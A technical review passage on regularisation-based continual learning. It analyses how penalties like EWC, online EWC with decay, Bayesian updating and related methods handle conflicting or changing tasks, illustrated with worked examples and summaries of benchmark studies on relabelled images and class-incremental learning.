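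*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) studies two teachers whose readout weights have opposite signs. If their features are also identical, the second teacher's outputs are the negative of the first's, as in the one-parameter example. But the student has a separate head for each task, so one head can learn +1 and the other −1 without any change to the shared weights.

Accuracy on an old task can fall even when the new task uses the same features in the same way. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), training on the second of two such tasks preserved the shared features but made them stronger. The network still held the old task's information, but a readout fitted to the features' earlier strength no longer decoded them correctly.

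### Compatible tasks that defeat a uniform penalty

The trade-off between performance on old and new tasks can look just as severe when the tasks share a solution. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, study two linear regression tasks with noisy labels generated from the same true parameters. Training on the second task adds a uniform penalty of strength μ on the squared distance from the parameters learned on the first.

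For tasks with a shared optimum, they split the final model's joint excess error, meaning the excess over the lowest possible summed error, into two parts:

- Forgetting is the increase in error on task A during training on task B.
- Intransigence is the excess error on task B after training on it, plus the excess error on task A immediately after learning it.

If the tasks conflict, the sum of forgetting and intransigence also includes the unavoidable error. In the one-parameter example, this sum is 2(1 + λ²)/(1 + λ)², which is never below 1. If the tasks share an optimum and there is enough informative data, the sum can approach zero.

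Yet Li and colleagues construct a compatible pair of tasks for which no uniform penalty brings it close to zero. The model has two weights, each multiplying its own input feature, and each task has n examples with a noise variance of 1. The features have these mean squares:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 1/n² |
| Task B | 1/n | 1/n |

Task A's data determine the first weight accurately, with an error variance of 1/n, but the second poorly, with an error variance of n. Task B's data alone would give an error variance of 1 for each. Training on task B should therefore keep the first weight and relearn the second. No single μ can do both, because keeping the first requires μ to be well above 1/n and relearning the second requires it to be well below 1/n.

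With n = 100, the expected errors are:

| Penalty during task B | Forgetting | Intransigence | Joint excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Uniform, μ = 0.01 (the best value) | 0.235 | 0.275 | 0.51 |
| Uniform, μ = 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fisher-weighted, λ = 1 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

More data would not fix the uniform penalty, whose best joint excess error approaches 0.5 as n grows, while the Fisher-weighted error is 2/n. The Fisher penalty works because it assigns an importance of 1 to the first weight and 1/n² to the second. In this case, it equals task A's loss up to a constant, so it gives the same result as joint training. Its forgetting is slightly negative because task B's data also improve the estimates that task A depends on. Li and colleagues conjecture that penalties using curvature could solve this kind of problem, and the calculation confirms it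 for this pair.

They also simulated tasks with 200 weights, where each feature was half as strong as the one before. In a moderately dissimilar pair, task B reversed the order of the first 15 strengths. With plain training, the model forgot task A, but a well-tuned uniform penalty reduced the error about as fast as joint training as the data grew. In a harder pair, task B also reversed the order of the next 15, and even the best uniform penalty did clearly worse than joint training. With 2,000 examples, some value of μ kept both forgetting and intransigence low for the moderately dissimilar pair, but none did for the harder one.

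Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* that the best uniform penalty can be worse than a well-chosen weighted one by an arbitrarily large factor. In their example, task A is informative about one weight and task B about the other. They also show that with a suitably weighted penalty, the error shrinks at the same rate as in joint training, and they derive a practical algorithm that closely resembles EWC. All their tasks share one set of true parameters, so these guarantees do not extend to conflicting maps.

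Uniform penalties do better in practice than these examples suggest. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) cites studies in which uniform penalties performed about as well as Fisher weighting. The theory concerns carefully chosen weights, often full matrices, whereas most implementations of EWC use a rough estimate of the Fisher matrix's diagonal.

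Even a penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix can miss a shared solution in classification. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) prove that this penalty prevents all forgetting in linear regression if some setting of the parameters fits every task perfectly, but show that the guarantee fails for linear classifiers. They analyse very weak penalties, for which training on a task amounts to moving to the nearest parameters, as measured by the penalty, that classify all its examples with a margin of at least 1.

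Suppose task A has the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a positive label. Training ends at the weights (1, 1), where both examples have a margin of exactly 1. The full Fisher matrix has equal diagonal entries and no off-diagonal entries, so the penalty is the same in every direction. Task B then adds the input (1, −1), also with a positive label. The nearest weights that give this input a margin of 1 are (1.5, 0.5), which reduce the margin of (0, 1) to 0.5. The weights (2, 1) would give all three examples a margin of at least 1.

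Moving to (2, 1) only increases an old margin, which does no harm, but the Fisher penalty still increases because it measures how much old predictions change, whether they improve or worsen. This problem does not arise in regression when the old outputs are fitted perfectly, because any change makes them worse.

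## Long sequences in which the map keeps changing

When two tasks conflict, the penalty's strength λ determines how the model divides the error between them. In a longer sequence, the number of earlier tasks also matters, because their importances add up. The one-parameter model y = θx again shows the effect. Suppose all tasks have the same inputs, with a mean square of 1, and task t needs θ = w_t, where w_t is either 1 or −1. Each task then has an importance of 1.

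### How the penalty stiffens

With λ = 1 and a single accumulated penalty, training on task t minimises

½(θ − w_t)² + ((t − 1)/2)(θ − θ_{t−1})²

The minimum lies at θ_{t−1} + (w_t − θ_{t−1})/t, which is the formula for a running average. After every task, θ is therefore the mean of all targets so far. After n tasks with target 1 and m tasks with target −1,

θ = (n − m)/(n + m)

If the first map lasted for n tasks, it takes n reversed tasks to bring θ back to zero and 9n to bring it to −0.8. With n = 100, the first reversed task moves θ by only 0.02, even though θ is exactly the joint optimum at every step.

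Stiffness also causes problems when tasks are compatible. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues show that, for a simplified task stream, a network trained with EWC steadily loses its ability to learn as tasks accumulate. Their method, *NORACL* (2026), adds neurons when a layer runs out of capacity and gives the new weights an importance of zero, so they can change freely. It matched or beat fixed networks sized in advance for the whole sequence, with 10–20% fewer parameters. However, extra neurons would not resolve the conflict between reversed targets.

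### What decay changes

Online EWC limits stiffness by shrinking old importances by a factor γ with each new task. *Progress & Compress* also multiplies the stored importance in the penalty by γ, a factor the formula given earlier leaves out. With γ = 0.9 and an importance of 1 per task, the stored importance levels off at 10, the limit given earlier. The penalty on the next task then has strength 9, while the task's own loss has strength 1, so each task moves θ a tenth of the way to its target.

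If θ starts at 1 and all later targets are −1, then after k reversed tasks

θ = −1 + 2 × 0.9ᵏ

This is 0.06 after six tasks and −0.04 after seven. The table compares decay with full accumulation after 100 tasks with target 1:

| Reversed tasks | θ, full accumulation | θ, γ = 0.9 | Loss on new map, γ = 0.9 | Loss on old map, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.87 | −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
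| 22 | 0.64 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The trade-off found earlier for two tasks still holds with decay. The square roots of the two losses still add up to √2, so moving θ to fit the new map better makes it fit the old one worse. *Progress & Compress* describes this as forgetting in a "graceful and controlled (rather than catastrophic) manner". The forgetting is gradual, but the old map is still eventually lost.

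*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies γ only to the stored sum, on the grounds that a second factor would discount earlier tasks twice. Each task then moves θ an eleventh of the way to its target, and θ crosses zero on the eighth reversed task. In this model, though, only the original formula discounts every old target by exactly γ per task. The choice does not affect the paper's experiments, which use γ = 1.

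Decay also makes θ noisier when the map stays the same. If each task's target is a noisy reading with variance 1, full accumulation averages the noise away, but with γ = 0.9 the variance of θ never falls below 0.053, as if the model had seen only 19 tasks. Decay helps only if a map lasts longer than the influence of earlier tasks. For example, when the target alternates between 1 and −1 with every task, θ stays within about 0.05 of zero.

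On *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of reinforcement-learning agents, EWC stopped improving after about 20 tasks, while online EWC with decay kept improving throughout the sequence. As the tasks became harder, online EWC forgot more and EWC forgot less.

### The assumption of one fixed θ

EWC's derivation uses the old posterior as the prior for the next task, which is valid if a single θ generated all the data. When the map changes, no such θ exists, so the model is misspecified.

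In the Gaussian model with a noise variance of 1, accumulated importance is the precision of the posterior, so the posterior variance after t tasks is 1/t, whatever the targets were. After 100 tasks of each kind, the posterior has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The two values that generated the data each lie 14 standard deviations from that mean, so the posterior is tightly concentrated around a value that was never correct.

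In *BAM*, Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) trace this problem to the law of total variance, which implies that new data reduce the posterior variance on average. That average is over data the model predicts, so surprising data can widen the posterior in some models, although they write that the reduction holds regardless of the data's actual distribution. In the Gaussian case with known noise, the formula for the variance does not contain the data, so the posterior always narrows.

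They also tested a probability that rose and fell between 0.2 and 0.8 in a cycle of 100 steps, with 15 yes-or-no observations per step. Ordinary Bayesian updating converged to the average, with an extremely low posterior variance. They argue that an intelligent agent should become less certain and learn faster when its environment changes.

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, separate misspecification from poor approximation. Their first experiment used five compatible two-class tasks with two-dimensional inputs and a network with ten hidden units. Instead of a single Gaussian, they represented the posterior by samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that draws from the exact posterior if it runs long enough. They then did the following:

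1. Draw samples of the weights after a task.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the samples.
3. Use the mixture as the prior for the next task, and sample again.

The same network reached 100% accuracy when trained on all five tasks together, so a shared solution existed, but it still forgot when trained on them in sequence. It did little better than a single-head network with a simple Gaussian posterior, and worse than one with a separate head for each task. Kessler and colleagues blame the second step, because the fitted mixture assigned too little probability to regions of weight space that later tasks needed. The experiment therefore does not show that exact updating would have failed on these tasks.

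Kessler and colleagues' second example has no approximation error. A model estimates a single mean from readings that arrive one at a time, around −1 in the first task and then around 1 in the second. After 110 readings from each task, the estimate ends near 0. With 20 readings from the first task and 200 from the second, the same calculation gives about 0.82, much closer to the second task's mean. They conclude that a misspecified model can forget even when inference is exact, and suggest a mixture model that can represent both means. Such a model would still have to infer which mean applies to the next reading.

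### A theorem that exact Bayesian learners do not forget

In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that exact Bayesian updates do not cause forgetting, even if the model is misspecified. The apparent conflict with Kessler and colleagues' result comes from different definitions of forgetting. Kessler and colleagues define it by performance on the old task, while Sanati and colleagues define it as an update losing information that the learner already had.

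In their test, the learner updates on data simulated from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new, so if its predictions change when averaged over many simulated updates, the learner has forgotten something.

The Gaussian model passes this test. Suppose the posterior for θ has a variance of 0.1. One more simulated reading reduces the variance to 0.0909 but also shifts the posterior mean by a random amount with variance 0.0091, and the two variances add up to the original 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the total rises to 0.111, so online EWC forgets in this sense.

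The theorem assumes that:

- the learner updates by Bayes' rule exactly, and the probabilities involved are well defined and finite;
- its predictions are an average over θ, weighted by the posterior;
- earlier states affect its predictions only through the current state.

The test never uses real data, so the proof doesn't need to assume that real data come from the model, and misspecification doesn't affect the result. Sanati and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't cover Laplace or variational approximations, so it doesn't apply to EWC in an ordinary neural network.

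The theorem also does not guarantee performance on old tasks. In the scalar model with full accumulation, 100 reversed tasks raise the loss on the old map from 0 to 0.5. The learner has still forgotten nothing by this definition, because the first 100 tasks count as much as before. A learner that never updates also forgets nothing by this definition.

### Convergence without a common minimiser

If the targets vary around a fixed centre, settling on the average can be a reasonable goal. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Continual Learning on Non-IID Data*, study linear regression tasks whose true parameters are

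w_t = w* + Δ_t

The deviation Δ_t must average zero given everything that happened earlier, and it must not be too heavy-tailed. For example, each task's parameters might be random draws from a fixed list, and w* is then their weighted average. The algorithm uses a quadratic penalty with the full curvature matrix, accumulated over all tasks. If the inputs of later tasks can grow without limit, it also includes a factor that reduces the weight of those tasks.

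Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the centre w* with probability 1, provided the inputs eventually carry enough information about every direction. The average loss over all tasks so far approaches the loss at w*. With bounded inputs, the gap shrinks at least as fast as √(log t / t).

Further training cannot remove the part of the loss at w* that comes from variation between tasks. For example, if a fair coin flip sets each scalar task's target to 1 or −1, θ converges to 0 and the loss stays at 0.5 per task. Zhu and colleagues accept this remaining loss and describe learning without forgetting as infeasible when the tasks have no common minimiser.

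In the paper's demonstration, 100 tasks with two parameters each came from three groups, centred on (4, 2), (5.5, −1.5) and (3, −1). Plain gradient descent jumped from group to group. The penalised estimate settled near the average of the three centres, about (4.17, −0.17) (the paper prints the first coordinate as 4), which is not close to the parameters of any group.

The theorem does not cover a lasting reversal. If the first 100 tasks have target 1 and all later ones have target −1, the deviations no longer have mean zero given the past. The running average still approaches −1, but at the slow rate calculated above.

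### Discounting old evidence

A learner can instead assume that θ changes. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings, does this by adding a little variance to the posterior before each reading. Kozdoba, Marecek and colleagues (2018), in *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that this added variance makes the influence of old readings fade exponentially. Without it, all past readings can count equally, as they do in the running average.

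*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) explains that decay, which divides the posterior variance by γ before each update, has the same effect as assuming that the parameters drift at random. In the scalar model with γ = 0.9, the variance rises from 1/10 to 1/9 before each task, which corresponds to an expected drift with a standard deviation of about 0.11 per task. A sudden reversal from 1 to −1 is 19 times as large, which is why online EWC takes seven tasks to cross zero.

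No single γ suits both slow drift and sudden jumps. The method in *Hedging Memory Horizons* therefore runs several models with different values of γ and gives more weight to those that have recently forecast better.

In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) instead condition only on the last N tasks. Each update should then add the evidence from the new task and remove that from the task that drops out of the window. Because the old data are gone, Bonnet and colleagues assume that all tasks in the window contributed equally, and remove 1/N of the accumulated evidence. This amounts to decay with γ = 1 − 1/N, except that parameters also drift back towards the original prior. Without the removal, the variance of each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/t and the network becomes rigid, which they call "catastrophic remembering".

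Bonnet and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on 200 Permuted MNIST tasks. On the tasks within the memory window, their method reached 91.4% accuracy, against 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for SI. A similar Bayesian method without forgetting eventually reached only about 70% on new tasks. Permuted MNIST changes the inputs rather than demanding different outputs for the same inputs, so the gain comes from keeping a small network able to learn, not from resolving a conflict between tasks.

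### Detecting a change

Constant decay discards evidence even when nothing has changed. Another approach keeps all the evidence until a change appears likely, then resets. One algorithm in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (2024) compares how well the beliefs accumulated since the last change and the original prior each predict the newest observation. If the probability of a change is high enough, the algorithm restarts from that prior.

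Li, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, partially reset the prior when they detect a change. They keep the old mean but divide the old variance by a constant β between 0 and 1, which widens the prior and so weakens the old evidence without erasing it. The probability of a change depends on how much better the widened prior predicts the new data than the unwidened one does, and on how often changes were expected.

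For example, suppose the estimate of θ has settled at 1 after 100 tasks, β is 0.01, and each task counts as one reading with a noise variance of 1. The widened prior makes a reading of −1 about 1.9 times as likely as the unwidened one does. If the prior probability of a change is 10%, one such reading raises it to only 17%. A greedy version, which decides after each task and never reconsiders, therefore keeps the old beliefs. It does the same after every later task, because the estimate moves slowly towards −1 and each new reading is a little less surprising than the last.

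Li, Boyd and colleagues therefore also track several possible histories in parallel, a technique called beam search. By the third reversed task, the most probable history is one with a change at the first reversed task. Under that history, θ is already at −0.5, compared with 0.46 under decay with γ = 0.9 and 0.94 under full accumulation.

### When to discard the old map

If the old map is obsolete and will not return, forgetting it is desirable because only accuracy on the current map matters. A common way to adapt is to retrain repeatedly on a window of recent data. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) instead proposes using machine unlearning, a set of techniques developed mainly for privacy requests, to remove the influence of outdated data from the trained model.

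Protecting old knowledge can do harm when the map keeps changing. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) argues that a change in a class the model already knows can make its stored representations misleading, so a learner has to revise old knowledge as well as retain it.

Often only part of the map changes, as when zeros and nines swap labels. Both uniform decay and the partial reset weaken the evidence about all ten digits, because widening the posterior removes the same amount of information in every direction. If the new data still include the other digits, the model can relearn them, but otherwise it may forget them even though their labels haven't changed. Cossu and colleagues consider selective forgetting difficult in deep networks because their representations are usually entangled.

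*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) tries to preserve a model's still-correct answers when the definitions of some image concepts change. The new model learns to imitate the old one only on concepts whose definitions stayed the same, and mostly on images that the change probably did not affect, because imitating all of the old model's outputs would also preserve its obsolete answers. The method requires knowing which definitions changed.

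If an old map returns after a full reset, the model has to relearn it from scratch. Nassar and colleagues instead store past batches of data and choose, for each new batch, which of them to include in the prior. They pick the combination that best predicts the new batch, with an optional preference for simpler models. By the 20th batch, there are more than 500,000 possible combinations of the 19 earlier ones, so they use a greedy search.

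On the cycling probability described above, this method followed the true value without the delay of change detection, and its uncertainty rose less when an earlier value came back. It can retain conflicting maps because it keeps the data for each and rebuilds θ when needed. The outcomes observed in the new batch act as a context signal, showing which map applies.

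## Experiments that give old inputs new labels

Relabelling images gives an ordinary network conflicting maps to learn from the same inputs. Few published experiments do this with networks trained using EWC, SI or MAS, and those that do rarely test the old labels afterwards. Most report a current-task score, which is accuracy on the current labels. A retention score is accuracy on earlier labels after training on later ones. Conflict caps the average retention score but not the current-task score, because a network that keeps training can learn each new set of labels in turn.

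The bound for two tasks extends to longer sequences. If all tasks count equally, the best fixed answer for an image is the label it receives most often. With ten equally common classes and labels that each task redraws at random, the expected accuracies, averaged over all tasks, are:

| Design | Best possible single function | Perfect on the last task only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks (label-permuted MNIST) | 36% | 28% |
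| 50 tasks (Random Label MNIST and CIFAR) | 17% | 12% |
| 400 tasks (label-permuted CIFAR-10) | 12.5% | 10% |

In the five-task design, a network that overwrites all but the last task falls 72 points short of a perfect score, and 64 of those points are unavoidable.

### Sine curves and permuted digits

He et al. (2019) ran an early test of this kind. They trained a network on ten sine curves, one after another, with random amplitudes between 1 and 5 and random phases between 0 and π. All the curves used inputs between −5 and 5, so the same input needed up to ten different outputs. The network had 50 units in each hidden layer and trained on each curve for 1,000 iterations of 128 points each.

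The best single function is the average of the ten curves, which has an expected mean squared error of about 3.1. Predicting zero everywhere gives about 5.2, and reproducing only the last curve gives about 6.2, so a network that completely overwrites the earlier curves does worse on average than one that always outputs zero.

The second experiment used five tasks made by shuffling the ten class labels of MNIST, so nothing in an image revealed the current task. A network with two hidden layers of 300 units trained on each task for 1,000 iterations with batches of 128 images, or just over two passes through the training set.

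The penalty-like method in both experiments was Bayesian Gradient Descent (BGD), not EWC. BGD stores a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for every weight, and updates the mean by

μ_i ← μ_i − η σ_i² × (average gradient for weight i)

Here η is a learning rate, and the average is over weights drawn from the stored Gaussians. A small σ_i marks a weight as important and makes it move slowly. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, BGD's rule for σ_i adds about h to 1/σ_i² at each small step. EWC's importances accumulate in much the same way, and both methods represent old knowledge as a Gaussian with independent weights.

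Unlike EWC, BGD slows a weight down without pulling it back to an old value. It also updates its importances at every step, so it doesn't need task boundaries. In the one-parameter model y = θx with η = 1, BGD's step size shrinks roughly as 1/t and θ follows a running average of the targets, as it does under fully accumulated EWC. In a real network, σ_i can grow again where the estimated curvature is negative.

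He and colleagues compared BGD with Adam, a standard optimiser with no protection for old tasks, and with three learners that first inferred the task from recent labelled examples. After all five MNIST tasks, every learner did well on the last one, but BGD and Adam were at chance on the other four. A network that fits the last permutation of the labels perfectly cannot do much better than chance on the earlier tasks, because two random permutations agree on only one digit in ten on average.

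However, the test was easier than an ordinary retention test. Before testing a task, He and colleagues gave each learner one labelled batch from it and let BGD and Adam take five gradient steps on that batch. Their parameters therefore differed from test to test, so the 36% ceiling for a single parameter setting no longer applied. BGD and Adam still performed at chance, while the task-inferring learners recovered the old labels from the same batch.

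MetaBGD, one of the successful learners, also used BGD's updates, but applied them to a set of starting weights. A few gradient steps on recent examples then turned these into weights for the current task. The same kind of protection thus worked once the network no longer had to perform all five tasks with one set of weights.

The sine curves gave the same result. All the learners fitted the last curve almost perfectly, but only the task-inferring ones could fit the third curve again after five steps on its data. He et al. then replayed the MNIST tasks for ten iterations each. The task-inferring learners were almost perfectly accurate one iteration after each switch, once they had received the first batch with the new labels, whereas BGD and Adam had to relearn each task from scratch.

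These results come from one method related to EWC at one tuned setting. A method with a much stronger penalty on weight changes might have retained performance on the first task and failed on the last, with a similar average across tasks.

### EWC, SI and MAS on a stream of permuted labels

Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested versions of all three penalties on relabelled images. Their networks trained on a million examples, one at a time, and could not store any. The labels were randomly permuted every 2,500 examples without warning, making 400 tasks. The datasets were CIFAR-10, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes) and mini-ImageNet (photographs in 100 classes).

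Because the learner did not know when tasks ended, Elsayed and Mahmood replaced the stored anchors and importances with running averages. At each step, weight i changed by

w_i ← w_i − α [g_i + κ Ω_i (w_i − w̄_i)]

where α is the learning rate, g_i the gradient on the current example and κ the penalty strength. The anchor w̄_i is a running average of the weight's own past values. The importance Ω_i is a running average of squared gradients in streaming EWC and of gradient magnitudes in streaming MAS. Streaming SI computes SI's usual ratio from running averages.

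For each method, they chose the settings with the highest accuracy over the whole stream. For streaming EWC these were:

| Dataset | Penalty strength κ | Anchor's decay factor per step | Share of the anchor from the current task, at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.999 | 92% |
| EMNIST | 1 | 0.9999 | 22% |
| mini-ImageNet | 1 | 0.9999 | 22% |

The last column follows from the decay factor and the task length. By the end of each CIFAR-10 task, the anchor consists almost entirely of weights from that same task. On the other two datasets, it mostly reflects the last few tasks. The original EWC of Kirkpatrick and colleagues keeps the anchor fixed throughout a new task, so these results do not show how it would behave.

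The streaming penalties scored well on the current task. On CIFAR-10, learners without protection against forgetting peaked slightly above 40% accuracy, while those with protection kept improving. On EMNIST, streaming EWC and MAS kept improving and beat methods designed only to preserve the ability to learn, but streaming SI got steadily worse. Streaming EWC was again among the best methods on mini-ImageNet, where the network learned only two layers on top of a fixed, pretrained one.

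This success is compatible with the bound because Elsayed and Mahmood scored each prediction against the current labels, just before the network learned from the example. A network can exceed 40% accuracy on the current CIFAR-10 labels at every stage of the sequence, even though no fixed copy of it could average more than about 12.5% over all 400 permutations.

They chose permuted labels because the features that distinguish the classes remain useful when the labels change. Cats still look different from lorries, so the network can adapt by changing only its last layer. A penalty can help it keep those features, and an anchor that moves with the weights lets the last layer adapt. When they permuted pixels instead, the old features became useless and streaming EWC's accuracy declined from task to task.

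The same task changes can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two scores. Permuting labels harms retention more than permuting pixels does, but it interferes less with learning the next task.

Elsayed and Mahmood also use the word "forgetting" differently. They measure it as accuracy in an early stretch of the stream minus accuracy in the last stretch, which detects whether the network has to relearn useful features but doesn't test any old labels. In a separate demonstration with held-out EMNIST images, they again used the permutation the network had just learned.

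They also tested a task that reverses its outputs, but did not include EWC. The correct output was the average of two of the 16 inputs, and its sign flipped every 200 steps. The best fixed function outputs zero, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Plain gradient descent got worse as the flips continued, even though the network only had to reverse the sign of its output weights. Their own method, which makes smaller updates to more useful weights, kept improving. Like BGD, it protects weights by limiting how fast they change rather than by pulling them back toward old values.

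Hiratani's experiment with remapped MNIST digits, described above, is one of the few that applied Fisher penalties to conflicting tasks and then measured performance on the old task.

### Random labels and the ability to keep learning

Other experiments give every image a new random label for each task. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023) used 1,200 images from MNIST in one experiment and 1,200 from CIFAR-10 in another. In each of 50 tasks, the network trained on the same images for 400 epochs in batches of 16, which was long enough to memorise arbitrary labels.

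These experiments tested whether a network could still learn the 50th set of labels as well as the first. They measured this ability, called plasticity, by the network's average accuracy on each task's labels while it trained on that task. A network could forget every earlier set of labels and still get a perfect score. Any fall in the score from one task to the next is avoidable in principle, because every task is equally hard for a freshly initialised network.

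To preserve plasticity, Kumar and colleagues propose L2 Init, a uniform penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values θ₀:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

If the current loss no longer depends on a weight, the weight drifts back to its initial value and becomes available for later tasks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this also keeps weights small and prevents units from becoming permanently inactive. They caution that the causes of plasticity loss remain unclear.

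EWC's anchor, by contrast, is a solution for the old labels, which are wrong for nearly all images in the new task. In the one-parameter model, let θ start at 0, with the first 100 tasks needing θ = 1 and the next needing θ = −1. With half the squared error as the task loss and λ = 0.01, L2 Init gives θ = 0.98 after each of the first 100 tasks and −0.98 after the reversal. EWC with full accumulation gives θ = 0.98 after the reversal.

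This difference arises partly from the anchor's position and partly because L2 Init's strength does not grow with the number of tasks. L2 Init also retains almost nothing of the old map here. After the reversal, its loss on that map is 1.96, compared with 2 after complete overwriting.

With the Adam optimiser, L2 Init kept its accuracy high on both random-label benchmarks. Accuracy declined considerably more with the usual penalty, which pulls weights towards zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a pull towards zero leaves the network with fewer independent features, whereas the initial weights provide a varied set. Pulling towards new random weights at every step worked badly, especially on Random Label MNIST, so the target has to stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues deliberately used small networks, which lose plasticity more readily.

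They compared L2 Init with EWC only on Permuted MNIST, where the maps do not conflict. After 20 tasks, with settings they had not tuned, the results were:

| Penalty | Average change on earlier tasks by the end | Average change after one further task | Current-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 Init, strength 0.001 | −63.4 points | −11.3 points | 81.1% |
| EWC, strength 10 | −39.0 points | −7.8 points | 75.8% |
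| Both | −51.1 points | −7.8 points | 80.0% |

EWC retained more but learned new tasks less well. Its current-task score would probably suffer more on random labels, but this experiment did not test that.

Researchers still use the random-label benchmarks. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* and *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* both use the design with 1,200 images and 400 passes. *NeuMoSync* includes EWC among its baselines on Random Label MNIST, Random Label CIFAR-10 and a version of CIFAR-10 with class labels shuffled between tasks. On these benchmarks, it again measures average accuracy on the current task. It measures how quickly networks relearn earlier tasks only on benchmarks with new classes or permuted pixels.

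If only current performance matters, faster overwriting can help. Man and colleagues swapped the labels of two random classes up to 500 times per pass through the data, or about once every 100 images. With swaps that frequent, a network with a constant learning rate fell to nearly chance accuracy, while one that adjusted its own learning rate kept improving. Periodically, it simulated training on recent examples with a slightly higher or lower rate and adopted the change if accuracy rose. The method had a drawback when labels were stable, because the learning rate tended to stay high after a period of frequent swaps.

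### When joint training is worse than starting again

EWC's penalty approximates joint training, so joint training on relabelled data shows what a more accurate penalty could achieve. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compared a network that trained on all data so far with one that started afresh on each task. Both had the same number of updates and the same batch size. Each was scored on its average performance on the current task throughout training on that task.

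In the Shuffled CIFAR-10 benchmark, each task randomly reassigns the labels of 10%, 30% or 50% of the training images. If the images are selected anew for each task and their new labels are drawn evenly from the ten classes, an image's original class is correct in 91%, 73% or 55% of tasks. Over a long sequence of tasks, no fixed function could average much higher accuracy than that on the training images.

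Joint training starts each task with an advantage because much of what it has learned still applies. But if the tasks conflict, it also settles at a higher error. Lanzillotta and colleagues express its net advantage on a task of N steps as

advantage = (C_fresh − C_joint)/N − I

C_fresh and C_joint are the total extra errors that each learner makes before it settles. I is the joint learner's final error minus the fresh learner's. The joint learner's head start, C_fresh − C_joint, matters less as tasks get longer, while I stays the same. If C_fresh is 300, C_joint is 100 and I is 0.1, joint training is better for tasks shorter than 2,000 steps and worse for longer ones.

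In the experiments, reassigning more labels lowered the advantage of joint training by about the same amount at every task length, and the advantage shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N. Shuffling pixels within an image patch, which leaves the labels unchanged, produced smaller values of I than shuffling labels.

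## Class-incremental learning: failure without conflicting maps

EWC also fails on task sequences in which no label changes, as in the earlier Split MNIST results. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, van de Ven and colleagues measured 98.2% accuracy for joint training but only 20.6% for EWC, less than a percentage point above plain training. Replay with 100 stored images per digit reached 88.8%.

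They found the same pattern on Split CIFAR-100, here divided into ten tasks of ten classes:

| Method | Task label given (10 options) | No task label (100 options) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 61.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 76.4% | 37.6% |
| Joint training | 78.8% | 49.8% |

With the task label, EWC comes within three points of joint training. Without it, the penalty gains almost nothing.

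### Comparisons that training never makes

A classifier's last layer has a weight vector A_k for each class k. An image with features φ gets the score A_k · φ for class k, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. After the network learns a new class j, it still labels an image from an old class i correctly only if A_i · φ > A_j · φ.

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, argue that no penalty can ensure this. A_j does not exist during the old task, and the old images are gone by the time it does. So the learner can neither measure the inequality nor train on it, even if the penalty perfectly preserves every comparison among the old classes.

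Their example has four points and no hidden layers. Task A contains classes 0 and 1, and task B contains classes 2 and 3. During task B, the weights for classes 0 and 1 stay frozen, which is the strongest possible protection. The scores are:

| Point | Correct class | Class 0, weights (−1, 0) | Class 1, weights (1, 0) | Class 2, weights (1, 2) | Class 3, weights (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
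| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The correct class always scores highest within its own task, but every point is mislabeled when the model chooses among all four classes. The first point still scores 1 for its own class, as it did after task A, but it now scores 4 for class 3.

Yet a joint solution exists that leaves the frozen weights unchanged. With (0, −1) for class 2 and (−1, −0.5) for class 3, all four points get the right label. A penalty on the old weights is zero for both solutions, so it doesn't favor the one that works.

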